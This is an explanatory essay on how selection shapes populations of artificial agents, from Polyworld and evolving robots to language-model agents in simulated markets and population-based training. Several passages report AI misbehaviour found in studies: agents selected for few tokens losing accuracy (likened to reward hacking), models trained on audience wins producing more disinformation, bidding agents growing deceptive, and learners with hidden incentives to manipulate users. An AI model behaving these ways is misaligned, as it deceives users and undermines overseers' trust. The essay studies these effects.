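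In early versions of Polyworld, newborns started with a good supply of energy that didn't come from their parents, so every birth added energy to the world. For a while, the only populations that evolved were what Yaeger called "indolent cannibals", which stayed close to their parents and children, mated with one another, killed one another and ate the dead. Yaeger explains in *Polyworld Movies*, a later commentary on recordings of the runs, that "children became an excellent energy source". To fix this, Yaeger required parents to give each child a share of their own energy. The static colonies disappeared, although looser clusters still sometimes formed.

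Colonies still evolved when Yaeger ran worlds in which dead animals left no food. The main advantage of staying put turned out to be that mates were always within reach. Free energy at birth might also have kept a colony going without cannibalism, if newborns could mate before their supply ran out. Anyone watching the colonies would have seen a great deal of killing and eating, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the animals had evolved to live by eating their young.

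Many of Polyworld's other solutions were just as crude. Its first successful population lived in a world with no edges and plenty of food. The animals ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. Animals circled food while eating it, or followed one another, only in the most recent run Yaeger describes. Yaeger had not yet analysed the networks that produced this behaviour.

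### Robots that pick their programs at random

Real robots can't multiply like the animals in Polyworld because the number of bodies is fixed, but their control programs can. *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* (Bredeche and Montanier, 2010) introduced mEDEA, a method in which programs compete for robots. Each robot runs a small neural network and continually broadcasts its weights to nearby robots. After a fixed time, it deletes its own weights, picks one set at random from those it has received, adds some noise, and runs the result. A robot that has received no weights stops and waits for another robot to come within range.

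Selection can occur even when each robot picks at random from the weights it has received, because weights that bring a robot close to many others end up on more lists and so have more chances of being picked. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues point out in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents* that this selection vanishes if every robot hears from every other robot in each generation. All sets of weights then have the same chance of being picked, and the population only drifts. This could easily have happened with their 20 real robots in a small arena, so they limited each robot's list to the first 17 sets of weights it received.

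Without a score, it is hard to tell whether the programs are improving. Bredeche and Montanier ran 100 simulations of 100 robots, in which the robots needed no food for 75 generations and then had to collect it for another 75. The number of active robots fell after the change and quickly recovered, except in three runs where every robot stopped. To compare programs from different times, they took one program from each of ten generations, copied each into ten robots, turned mutation off, and counted the copies after 100 more generations. Later programs generally left more copies than earlier ones, both with and without the need for food.

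Another experiment added a "sun" to an empty arena. Robots could sense its direction and distance, but it gave them no energy or other benefit, and every 50 generations it moved to the opposite end. Bredeche and colleagues inspected one run for each of 213 combinations of population size and radio range. In 59% of them, the robots came to gather at the sun. In 8% they gathered on the side away from it, and in 20% the population died out. With at least 50 robots, 85% of runs ended with all the robots heading for the sun. Real robots often did the same, though with so few of them the behavior sometimes disappeared and came back.

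The sun is useful to these robots only because other robots go there, and a robot that meets others gets its program copied. An observer might think that the robots wanted to be near the sun. They do not need to represent copying, or even meeting, for this to work. *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2018) notes that later versions of mEDEA added an explicit fitness function to balance a task against survival.

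### A much larger world

The grid world of Bejjani and colleagues holds far more agents, over 60,000 in its largest runs. Its formal model, the "ecological game", is a stochastic game (the usual model of several agents in one environment) without the reward function. It has a set of agents I, a set of states S, a probability distribution over starting states, a set of actions A, and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. A population function Γ(sₜ) records births and deaths. Agents cannot see the whole world, so an observation function O(sₜ, i) determines what agent i senses. This definition does not rank states, so a run in which every agent dies is as valid as one in which they flourish.

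Bejjani and colleagues use the term "biomass" for the material that creatures need to make offspring. The total amount of biomass never changes, and it stays in place until a creature eats it, whereas water flows downhill to the sea. Energy grows slowly on uneaten biomass. When a creature dies, it drops everything it was carrying. Every creature senses its age, health and supplies, and whatever lies on its square. Some versions of the creatures can also sense which way they are facing, and some can see the surrounding 7 × 7 patch of squares.

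Networks with a compass have 22,465 weights. At each step, a network turns the current sensor readings into probabilities for the possible actions, and the simulator draws an action from them. Mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each child's weights. Runs last 2 million steps unless the population dies out first, and the largest runs take 10 to 14 hours on a single graphics processor.

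#### Trips inland

In a landscape called Beach, the creatures have water on one side and dry land on the other. In a typical run where they had no compass, those that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of those in the water wandered ashore, failed to find their way back, and died. Each of these deaths moved a little biomass from the sea to the land, where the survivors couldn't safely reach it. After 125,000 steps nearly all the biomass was on land and few creatures were left, and the last one died at about 185,000 steps.

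With a compass, the same decline begins, but some creatures start travelling inland, eating, and returning to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and say it has occurred when uneaten biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. They ran each world size four times with a compass and four times without.

| World size | Starting population | Mining, with compass | Start of mining in each run, with compass (thousand steps) | Died out, with compass | Mining, no compass | Died out, no compass |
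|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 35, 90, 40, 60 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 105, 50, 30, 45 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 145, 50, 55, 90 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 105, none, 50, 20 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | none, 70, 10, none | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

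The compass makes the clearest difference. World size matters too, although mining reduced the biomass on land by about 80% in the smallest world and by only 11 to 16% in the largest, which is not far above the threshold. Without a compass, collapse takes longer in larger worlds. Populations lasted at most 90,000 steps at 128 × 128 and between 280,000 and 1,085,000 at 512 × 512. The four largest ones might have needed more than 2 million steps to die out.

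Because four runs is a small sample, Bejjani and colleagues compared two of the sizes over 192 runs. Mining started at about 6 times the rate in 512 × 512 worlds as in 128 × 128 worlds. It started at about 35 times the rate with a compass as without one, though the margin of error is wide (14 to 89). They also tested whether one large world behaves like many small ones with the same total area and starting population. Mining appeared in all 4 runs at 512 × 512 and 15 of 16 at 256 × 256, but unreliably across 64 runs at 128 × 128. Walsman's explanation, in John's article, is that early bad luck is less likely to wipe out a large population, which gives useful behaviour more time to establish itself. The descendants of a successful mutant can also spread throughout a connected world, but not between separate simulations.

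The size of the starting population, by contrast, made little difference. On a 256 × 256 beach, populations that began with 128 creatures discovered mining about as often as those that began with 8,192. Within 50,000 steps they had all reached similar sizes, because the food supply limited how many creatures could survive.

#### Sight and attack

In another landscape, Ocean, creatures could attack. An attack killed everything in the 3 × 3 block of squares in front of the attacker, and any creature could then eat what the dead had dropped. Bejjani and colleagues compared creatures that had sight and a compass with "blind" ones that had only the compass. These are averages over four runs each:

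| World size | Population, sighted | Population, blind | Share of actions that were attacks, sighted | Share of actions that were attacks, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
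| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 1.1% | 14.8% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Sighted creatures killed about three victims for every four attacks, whatever the size of the world. They also spent less time moving and more time eating than blind creatures, and their populations were larger. In the two larger worlds, blind creatures attacked more often and usually missed.

The results from the smaller worlds are harder to interpret. One blind run at 128 × 128 died out, and its last survivors attacked so often that they pushed up the average. Without that run, the blind creatures attacked 1.1% of the time, the same as the sighted ones, and killed more per attack. Two of the blind runs in the smaller worlds had more than one kill per attack, which is possible because an attack covers nine squares. Bejjani and colleagues noticed that blind creatures sometimes crowded into clusters, where even a careless attack would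 hit another creature. A high kill rate alone is therefore poor evidence of hunting skill. The sighted creatures' efficient killing is stronger evidence because they did not crowd together. However, the figures don't measure how often the killer went on to eat the victim's supplies.

### Pressure, adaptation and goals

Bejjani and colleagues do not measure the covariance between any trait and the number of offspring, or report a neutral control in which copying and mutation continue as usual but survivors are picked at random. Their evidence of selection pressure is therefore indirect, but still strong. Drift has no preferred direction, so it is very unlikely to have produced mining in every compass run in the three largest worlds and in only one of the twelve runs without a compass. The size of mutations also mattered. With noise a tenth of the usual size, populations failed to develop new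 behaviour and died out, and with noise ten times the usual size, they died out every time. The battles between mEDEA programs are more direct evidence, because earlier and later designs run in the same place and their copies are counted.

Behaviour also adapted. A miner leaves the water, eats, and returns before it dries out, which looks purposeful and keeps it alive. But this adaptation occurs in individuals and their lineages, and in the worlds without a compass, selection did not stop populations from stranding their own food supply on the beach.

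It is much harder to tell whether a miner has an internal goal. Its network has no memory, so each action depends only on what the creature senses at that moment. But it can sense how much water and biomass it is carrying, so it could make a trip inland and back without any representation of the sea, by walking in one compass direction when it has plenty of water and in the opposite direction when water runs low.

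Results from other landscapes fit this explanation. At 512 × 512, creatures with a compass mined in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus. Around a lake they mined in two runs and died out in the other two, and along a channel they mined in three and died out in one. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that walking straight east or west always leads back to water on the island and the isthmus, while no such rule works for the lake or the channel. A creature that knew where the water was should have done better around the lake.

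The creatures may still have goals. A network might make its creature turn back at a particular water level, much as a thermostat switches on at a particular temperature, and nobody has looked inside the networks to check. But an agent that carries nothing over from one step to the next can't form a plan and stick to it, so the lack of plans in such agents is very weak evidence about what selection would produce in agents with memory and far larger networks. Experiments in which agents evolve their own internal reward functions bear more directly on that question.

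### Are the rules a hidden score?

A sceptic could say that all these worlds have fitness functions, which their designers wrote as rules about living and reproducing. A creature on the grid can't have a child until it has saved enough biomass, so collecting biomass is in effect its score. Bredeche and Montanier describe mEDEA as coping with an "implicit fitness function hidden in the environment".

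Small changes to the rules also change what evolves. In Tierra, the length of a program's turn depended on its size raised to a power that Ray chose. With a power of 1, selection favoured neither large nor small programs, and a higher power favoured large ones. Giving every program the same number of instructions per turn favoured small ones. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from an attack on the grid, creatures attacked less and populations grew. Starting with more biomass on the map made mining more reliable and extinction rarer.

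Yet the rules of these worlds do not give each design a value, as a score does. The 45-instruction parasite leaves no copies when it is alone, many when it lives among 80-instruction hosts, and few among resistant 79-instruction programs. On the beach, walking inland is nearly suicidal at first but becomes advantageous later, because the dead have left so much food there. In both cases fitness changed while the rules stayed the same. An experimenter who wrote that fitness as a function would have to include the behaviour of every other organism in the world, and might have no practical way to calculate it except by running the world. Lehman and colleagues make the similar point that many programs have results nobody can work out without running them.

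A written score can also pull a population away from anything useful for survival. In one Polyworld experiment that *Polyworld Movies* describes, Yaeger selected animals for the complexity of their neural activity. Complexity rose to about three times the level it had reached under natural selection in another set of runs, but the animals never paid much attention to the food. (Natural selection hadn't done well in that particular landscape either, so the comparison is a loose one.)

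The sceptic has a stronger case against the claim that such populations evolve free of the designer's choices. Ray argued that unless organisms copy themselves, the simulator must determine in advance how selection works. By that standard, the grid is less open than Tierra. Tierra's parasites evolved a new way of copying themselves, but creatures on the grid can't, because the simulator copies their weights when they take the action "reproduce".

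Whether the rules count as a score hardly affects whether the population is under optimization pressure. Either removing the reward function left a score in place, or selection can work without one. The distinction matters more to a designer who wants to predict what will evolve, because a written score can be read before the run begins, even if it turns out to favour something unexpected. Yaeger had only Polyworld's rules to read, and learned what they favoured by watching colonies of cannibals and then removing the corpses.

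## How selection changes traits that nobody scores

Selection can change a trait that has no effect on survival if the trait is linked to one that does. In 1977 a drought killed most of the ground finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. The birds ate the small seeds first, which gave an advantage to those that could crack large ones. According to CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, the survivors were heavier on average than the original population and had deeper, longer beaks. Weight and beak depth helped them survive, but biologists found no evidence that beak length did. Beak length may have increased only because birds with deep beaks tend to have long ones.

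If offspring inherit the link between two traits, selecting for one will also change the other in the next generation. The change in the trait that wasn't directly selected for is called a correlated response. Someone who breeds agents for one quality can therefore alter others without measuring or even knowing about them.

### Two traits, one of them under selection

Biologists usually describe correlated responses with an equation for the change in several traits over one generation:

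Δz = G × β

In the equation Δz = Gβ, Δz lists the changes in the trait means. G is a table of heritable variation, with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits everywhere else. β lists the direct selection on each trait, meaning how much relative fitness changes with that trait while the others stay the same. Hansen and Houle, in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, credit the equation to a 1979 paper by Russell Lande. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) supplied a way to estimate β in natural populations. The equation has the same form as the matrix and slopes that Frank derived from the Price equation, but it counts only differences that parents pass on.

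For two traits, as Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, writes them out, the responses are

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

If the second trait has no effect of its own on fitness, β₂ is zero and the trait's response is G₁₂β₁. Selection on the first trait therefore still changes the second unless their covariance, G₁₂, is zero.

Suppose the traits are the length of an agent's answers, in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and their accuracy, in percentage points. Suppose also that the heritable differences between agents have a standard deviation of 100 tokens for length and 20 points for accuracy, with a correlation of 0.8. Then G₁₁ is 100² = 10,000, G₂₂ is 20² = 400, and G₁₂ is 0.8 × 100 × 20 = 1,600. If each extra token lowers relative fitness by 0.002 and accuracy has no effect on fitness, then in one generation length changes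 by 10,000 × (−0.002) = −20 tokens and accuracy by 1,600 × (−0.002) = −3.2 points.

A small reward for accuracy may not stop it from falling. If each extra point of accuracy raises relative fitness by 0.004, accuracy changes by −3.2 + 400 × 0.004 = −1.6 points, so it falls even though selection directly favours it. It stops falling only when each point raises relative fitness by 0.008, which is the fitness value of four tokens.

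Holsinger describes a similar case in a population of bugs. After a storm on the shore of Lake Michigan, researchers collected 94 bugs, 39 of them alive. Other things being equal, bugs with a larger thorax were more likely to survive. Yet the survivors' thoraxes were, if anything, slightly smaller, because bugs with a large thorax also tended to have large wings, which were a serious disadvantage.

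Correlated responses can also be large. Garter snakes in inland California have about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal snakes. Using the equation, Arnold estimated that 49% of the difference in tail vertebrae came from selection on the number of body vertebrae. The estimate assumes that selection caused the differences and that G stayed constant.

G often changes. Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023), in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, point out that the equation can also fail when an unmeasured trait is correlated with the measured ones. They kept three populations of nematode worms for 50 generations in a growth medium that became saltier for the first 35, and tracked body size and six aspects of movement. Selection measured in the ancestral population predicted the overall direction of change across the traits, but individual traits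 sometimes changed in the opposite direction to the selection on them. Most of the heritable variation lay along one combination of traits, which only partly matched the combination selection favoured.

In language models, answer length and accuracy are linked because a model that writes out its working can solve a problem in steps. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave several models 31 different instructions for answering maths questions. On one set of problems, GPT-4o got 42% right when told to give only the final answer, using about 10 tokens, and 81% when told to think step by step, using 586. When told not to use proper grammar, it got 79% with only 189 tokens. Most questions seemed to need some minimum number of tokens, and extra length beyond that helped very little. The covariance between length and accuracy therefore depends on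 how long the answers already are. If selection favoured shorter answers, agents that pad theirs could drop hundreds of tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, but further shortening would start to cause errors.

### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put populations of language-model agents under selection for either accuracy or low token use. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them how they were paid, that they could go bankrupt, or whether their answers were right.

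Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, agents paid only for wrong answers, at 500 each, and in the token condition they paid only for output tokens, at 1 each. The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the chosen agent's prompt "with variation". They had made the founding prompts the same way, from a two-sentence original that asked for a numeric answer without specifying a method. They did not tell Sonnet the payment rule.

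An agent in the accuracy condition had to get 80% of its answers right to break even, and three wrong answers in a row would bankrupt a new agent. In the token condition, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The founding agents got 37% right and used about 310 tokens per answer, far from both break-even points. At that rate, an agent in the token condition would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

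Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments. There they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also picked at random. These are averages over the ten runs:

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | Correlation between the two traits | Founding lineages left at the end | Share of final agents from the largest lineage | Agents replaced per round |
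|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.82 | 5.1 | 47% | 0.74 |
| Token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 0.81 | 1.3 | 93% | 1.99 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 0.78 | 6.7 | 32% | 2 |

No token run ended with higher accuracy or token use than any accuracy run. Selection was probably still acting on the token runs when they stopped, because an agent using 160 tokens loses 60 units a round.

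The collapse in accuracy is an unusually clean example of a correlated response. In the token condition, two agents that used the same number of tokens earned the same amount however many answers they got right, so direct selection on accuracy was zero. Biologists can't be this certain because they have to estimate direct selection from data, and a trait they didn't measure may always be responsible for what looks like direct selection.

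Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral runs, so selection can't have created it. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute it to the underlying model. (The figure describes how agents behaved on average over their lifetimes, whereas G counts only what they pass on. Pilgrim and colleagues estimate neither G nor β, so their results fit the direction the equation predicts without testing its numbers.)

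The agents inherit prompts written in plain English, so anyone can read what evolved. Prompts from the last rounds of the accuracy condition include "Double-check your calculations", "you think out loud" and "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed". Those from the token condition include "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". None of the fragments that Pilgrim and colleagues print mentions money or bankruptcy. An agent with the silent prompt follows an instruction to be brief, but has no information that brevity kept its ancestors from going bankrupt.

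The family trees also show how harsh selection was in the token condition. In eight of its ten runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Replacing agents removes some lineages by chance, but the neutral runs replaced agents at a nearly identical rate and kept about five times as many lineages. The accuracy condition also lost more lineages than the neutral condition, even though it replaced far fewer agents.

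### What the neutral runs add

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% with selection, but selection doesn't explain the whole rise. In the neutral runs, where survival was random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, and answers got longer. The most likely cause is the rewriting. A model asked to vary a bare prompt may tend to elaborate on it, and a more elaborate prompt may lead the agent to show its working. In the Price equation, that tendency belongs in the transmission term.

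The rise in the neutral runs wasn't statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 uncorrected). With only ten runs, the result is weak evidence of a bias, and its lack of significance isn't evidence against one. Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out a bias, so they compare each market with the neutral runs as well as with its own starting point.

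Which condition shows the larger effect depends on the baseline. Compared with the start, accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy condition and fell by 27 in the token condition. Compared with the neutral runs at round 25, it was 27 points higher in the accuracy condition and 57 points lower in the token condition. The two baselines differ because accuracy also rose in the neutral runs. Selection for short answers reduced accuracy to 10% despite whatever was pushing it up.

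The opposite correlated response, in which selection for accuracy lengthens answers, is less certain. Answers became longer when only accuracy affected payment, as the equation predicts, but they ended only 60 tokens longer than in the neutral runs, and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.212). The increase may have come from selection for accuracy or from the rewriting alone.

### How much the market shows

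The token result is interesting because the population came to cut corners without any agent noticing or responding to the incentive. The usual explanation for why sellers cut corners requires sellers who notice that they profit from it. The bad answers themselves were predictable, since anyone who rewards answers without checking them, and penalizes the working, should expect bad answers. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a link between traits that was already well known, so the outcome can't have surprised them much.

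Pilgrim and colleagues say the result looks somewhat like reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. They distinguish the two because their agents had no reward to collect. Training an agent not to chase rewards would not have prevented this collapse.

Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge most of their experiment's limits. They used one model and an artificial task, and tuned the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The agents didn't trade, talk to one another or set prices. The two markets differ in both fines and token costs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Pilgrim and colleagues also didn't test a market that both charged for tokens and fined errors. Most deployments would resemble that market, and by the two-trait arithmetic, the outcome there depends on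 how the token price compares with the fine.

They also call their design "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". That seems right, but it fits poorly with their statement elsewhere that selection emerges from market dynamics instead of a specified fitness function. A program computes each agent's profit and breeds from the top five, so fitness here is explicit even though the agents never see the score. How often competition between real companies would select agents this way is disputed, and the experiment provides little evidence on that question.

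Correlations that nobody has noticed would be more worrying. Pilgrim and colleagues mention that models fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned much more broadly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts in pairs. A simulated audience chose between them, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. This process selects among outputs and, unlike selection in the arithmetic market, changes the model's weights. El and Zou then checked for five kinds of harmful content that the audience hadn't been asked to judge. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, for instance, rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%.

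In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6%. A side effect found in one model may therefore not carry over to another, even when the same audience is choosing.

Selection may favour these changes directly rather than produce them as correlated responses. A false claim about a product can persuade customers to buy it, and when it does, selection favours misrepresentation even though no one wrote it into the score. An unscored trait can spread because it helps agents win or because it accompanies something else that does, and the remedy depends on which. If lying wins customers, the designer has to change the setup so that it no longer does. A trait that only accompanies something useful might disappear with a different model or a different way of varying the prompts.

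### Agents that know the game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, also selected language-model agents across generations, but told the agents about the selection. Twelve agents played a game in which one player gives away some of its resources and the other receives twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but any single player can do better by keeping its resources. Donors saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round and how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved. Agents were told in the system prompt to finish with as much as possible, and that the best-performing half would survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote strategies of their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

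Only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents improved on average. A first-generation agent planned to give 40% of its resources in the opening round, while a tenth-generation agent planned to give 62% and had detailed rules for penalising agents that gave little. GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five runs, and the opening gift in the sample strategies fell from 20% to 6%. Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash varied a lot, and several promising runs ended in a crash. Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away at least 50% on average in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed.

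When Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend their own resources to take resources away from recipients, the Claude agents did even better. Gemini agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters, compared with 0.06% for Claude agents, and made themselves poorer.

Selection's contribution is much harder to identify here than in the arithmetic market, because an agent that knows the goal and reads previous winners' advice can work out a better strategy without selection. In the most extreme case, *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), there was no selection at all. Agents bid against each other for contracts, reviewed what had happened, and rewrote their own instructions. Where the rules allowed deception, one model's share of bids won rose from 12% to 56% after a single revision, and its bids became more deceptive. Ying and colleagues call this evolution, although it is learning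 within one agent's life.

Vallinder and Hughes had both processes running at once. In six generations of their best Claude run, the surviving agents were increasingly generous compared with those removed, and the same was true in two generations of the best GPT-4o run. The covariance term in the Price equation measures this difference between survivors and the rest. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation might therefore have risen among the Claude agents and fallen among the GPT-4o agents even if the survivors had been picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't exclude this, and suggest testing it by comparing the strategies that new agents write when the rest of the population stays fixed.

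## What a selecting outer loop does to short-sighted learners

The creatures on the grid and the agents in the arithmetic market did not learn during their lives, but most AI systems learn. One way to make a learning system safer is to make it myopic, which means training it to improve only its immediate result. If a recommender system gets credit only for predicting the current click, its training gives it no reason to change users so that their later clicks are easier to predict.

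Selection among myopic learners can remove this protection. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained populations of myopic learners and repeatedly copied the best performers. Many learners came to give up immediate reward for later reward, although the reward and the learning rule had not changed.

### Population-based training

The training of a neural network depends on settings that the training itself doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced a way to tune these settings while the networks are still learning. The version that Krueger and colleagues used has four steps:

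1. Train several learners in parallel, each with its own weights and settings.
2. After a fixed number of learning steps, called the interval, rank the learners by performance.
3. Replace the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both weights and settings.
4. Randomly perturb every learner's settings, leave the weights alone, and return to step 1.

The learning in step 1 is the inner loop, and the rest is the outer loop. Engineers use population-based training to tune settings, but step 3 also copies weights, so it selects directly among behaviours many times in a single training run.

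Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the ranking score need not be the quantity the inner loop optimises, though the two should be correlated. For machine translation, they ranked networks directly on a standard measure of translation quality. Using a separate score is useful, but the two loops can then favour different behaviour in a learner.

The outer loop can be short-sighted too. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes population based training as greedy because it copies the networks that are performing best at the time, which can hurt performance later in training. Engineers who set the learning rate by hand often keep it high for much of the run before lowering it, and their networks can end up performing better.

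### Hidden incentives

A recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting clicks, or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such shifts can be good, as when an effective collision alarm changes its own data by making crashes rarer, as its designers hoped. But *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), which studies how to optimise a model while accounting for such shifts, warns that doing so can amount to getting people to behave in ways that make them easy to classify.

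Krueger and colleagues use four terms for a learner's relation to an incentive:

- An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would, with enough capacity and training, come to behave that way more often than chance predicts.
- It is *hidden* from a learner that would not.
- A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

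If some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive the unpredictable ones away. A myopic learning rule can hide this incentive because it ignores how a recommendation changes the later audience. An outer loop that ranks recommenders after their audiences have changed can reveal it. Even then, a recommender may not act on the incentive, perhaps because learning which articles drive people away is too hard.

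A designer who relies on myopia therefore has to check the whole training procedure, including any tuning around it. Changing the procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

### A game against the previous move

If a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, an observer can't easily tell whether the incentive was hidden or too hard to act on. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

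One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's immediate reward by 1/2, whatever it did at the previous step. But it also puts the agent in the upper row at the next step, where its reward is 1 lower. If an agent cooperates with a fixed probability p, its average reward per step is (p − 1)/2, which rises steadily from −1/2 for an agent that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates.

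The agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely, with future rewards given zero weight. On average, each learning step therefore makes defection more likely. Cooperating means giving up reward now for reward later, so an agent passes this test by defecting.

The agents almost always passed without an outer loop, but they often failed under population-based training when the population was large and the outer loop acted at short intervals. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. They expected larger populations to fail more often because they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop can copy. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to act.

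The Price equation also helps explain why the interval between rankings matters. Cooperators tend to rank higher and leave more copies, so the covariance between cooperation and copying is positive. The transmission term covers what a copy learns before the next ranking, and it is negative because learning makes the copy defect more. A shorter interval leaves less time for learning to undo the effect of selection. Selection may also favour low learning rates, since a cooperator that learns slowly stays cooperative for longer.

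None of this requires an internal goal. The agent can't observe its previous action, and its single number can't also represent the next step.

The other test involves predictions instead of actions. At each step, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Compared with a guess of zero, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. The worse guess therefore lowers the total error over the two steps if that variance is greater than 0.25. Learners trained by gradient descent alone did not use this strategy, while those in large populations with an outer loop often did.

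### Selection after every step

Population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval between rankings was a single step. Because each ranking used only the reward from the last step of its interval, the outer loop's time horizon was then no longer than the learners'. A longer horizon therefore can't explain the cooperation in that case, though it could when the outer loop ranks learners after many steps, once earlier defections have lowered their rewards.

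Krueger and colleagues attribute this result to a correlation between an agent's policy and its situation. An agent's policy usually changes gradually, so an agent that is likely to cooperate now was probably likely to cooperate one step ago. That agent is therefore more likely to be in the lower row of the table, where rewards are higher. A steady cooperator gets 0 and a steady defector gets −1/2, so the cooperator ranks higher, even though it would have ranked higher still by defecting this once.

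They illustrate this with five agents that don't learn. All five are cooperating and getting 0 when agent 1 switches to defection. It gets 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another agent, say agent 2. At the next step, both defect. Agent 2 gets 1/2 because its previous action was to cooperate, while agent 1 gets −1/2 because it had already defected, and drops to last place. The outer loop then replaces agent 1 with a copy of agent 2.

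The cycle soon ends under Krueger and colleagues' own rules, although they write that it repeats. The copy of agent 2 is also a defector, so two defectors now get −1/2 and three cooperators get 0. The outer loop replaces the defectors with cooperators, and within a few steps all five agents are cooperating again.

In a population of pure defectors, the first agent to cooperate gets −1, ranks last and is removed at once. Selection after every step may therefore be better at preserving cooperation than at starting it. In the experiments, some cooperation was present from the start, because the agents began with random policies centred on an even chance of cooperating.

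Two control experiments separated the effect of the longer horizon from the effect of the correlation. In one, REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer loop and optimised the sum of rewards over the interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer horizon caused the cooperation.

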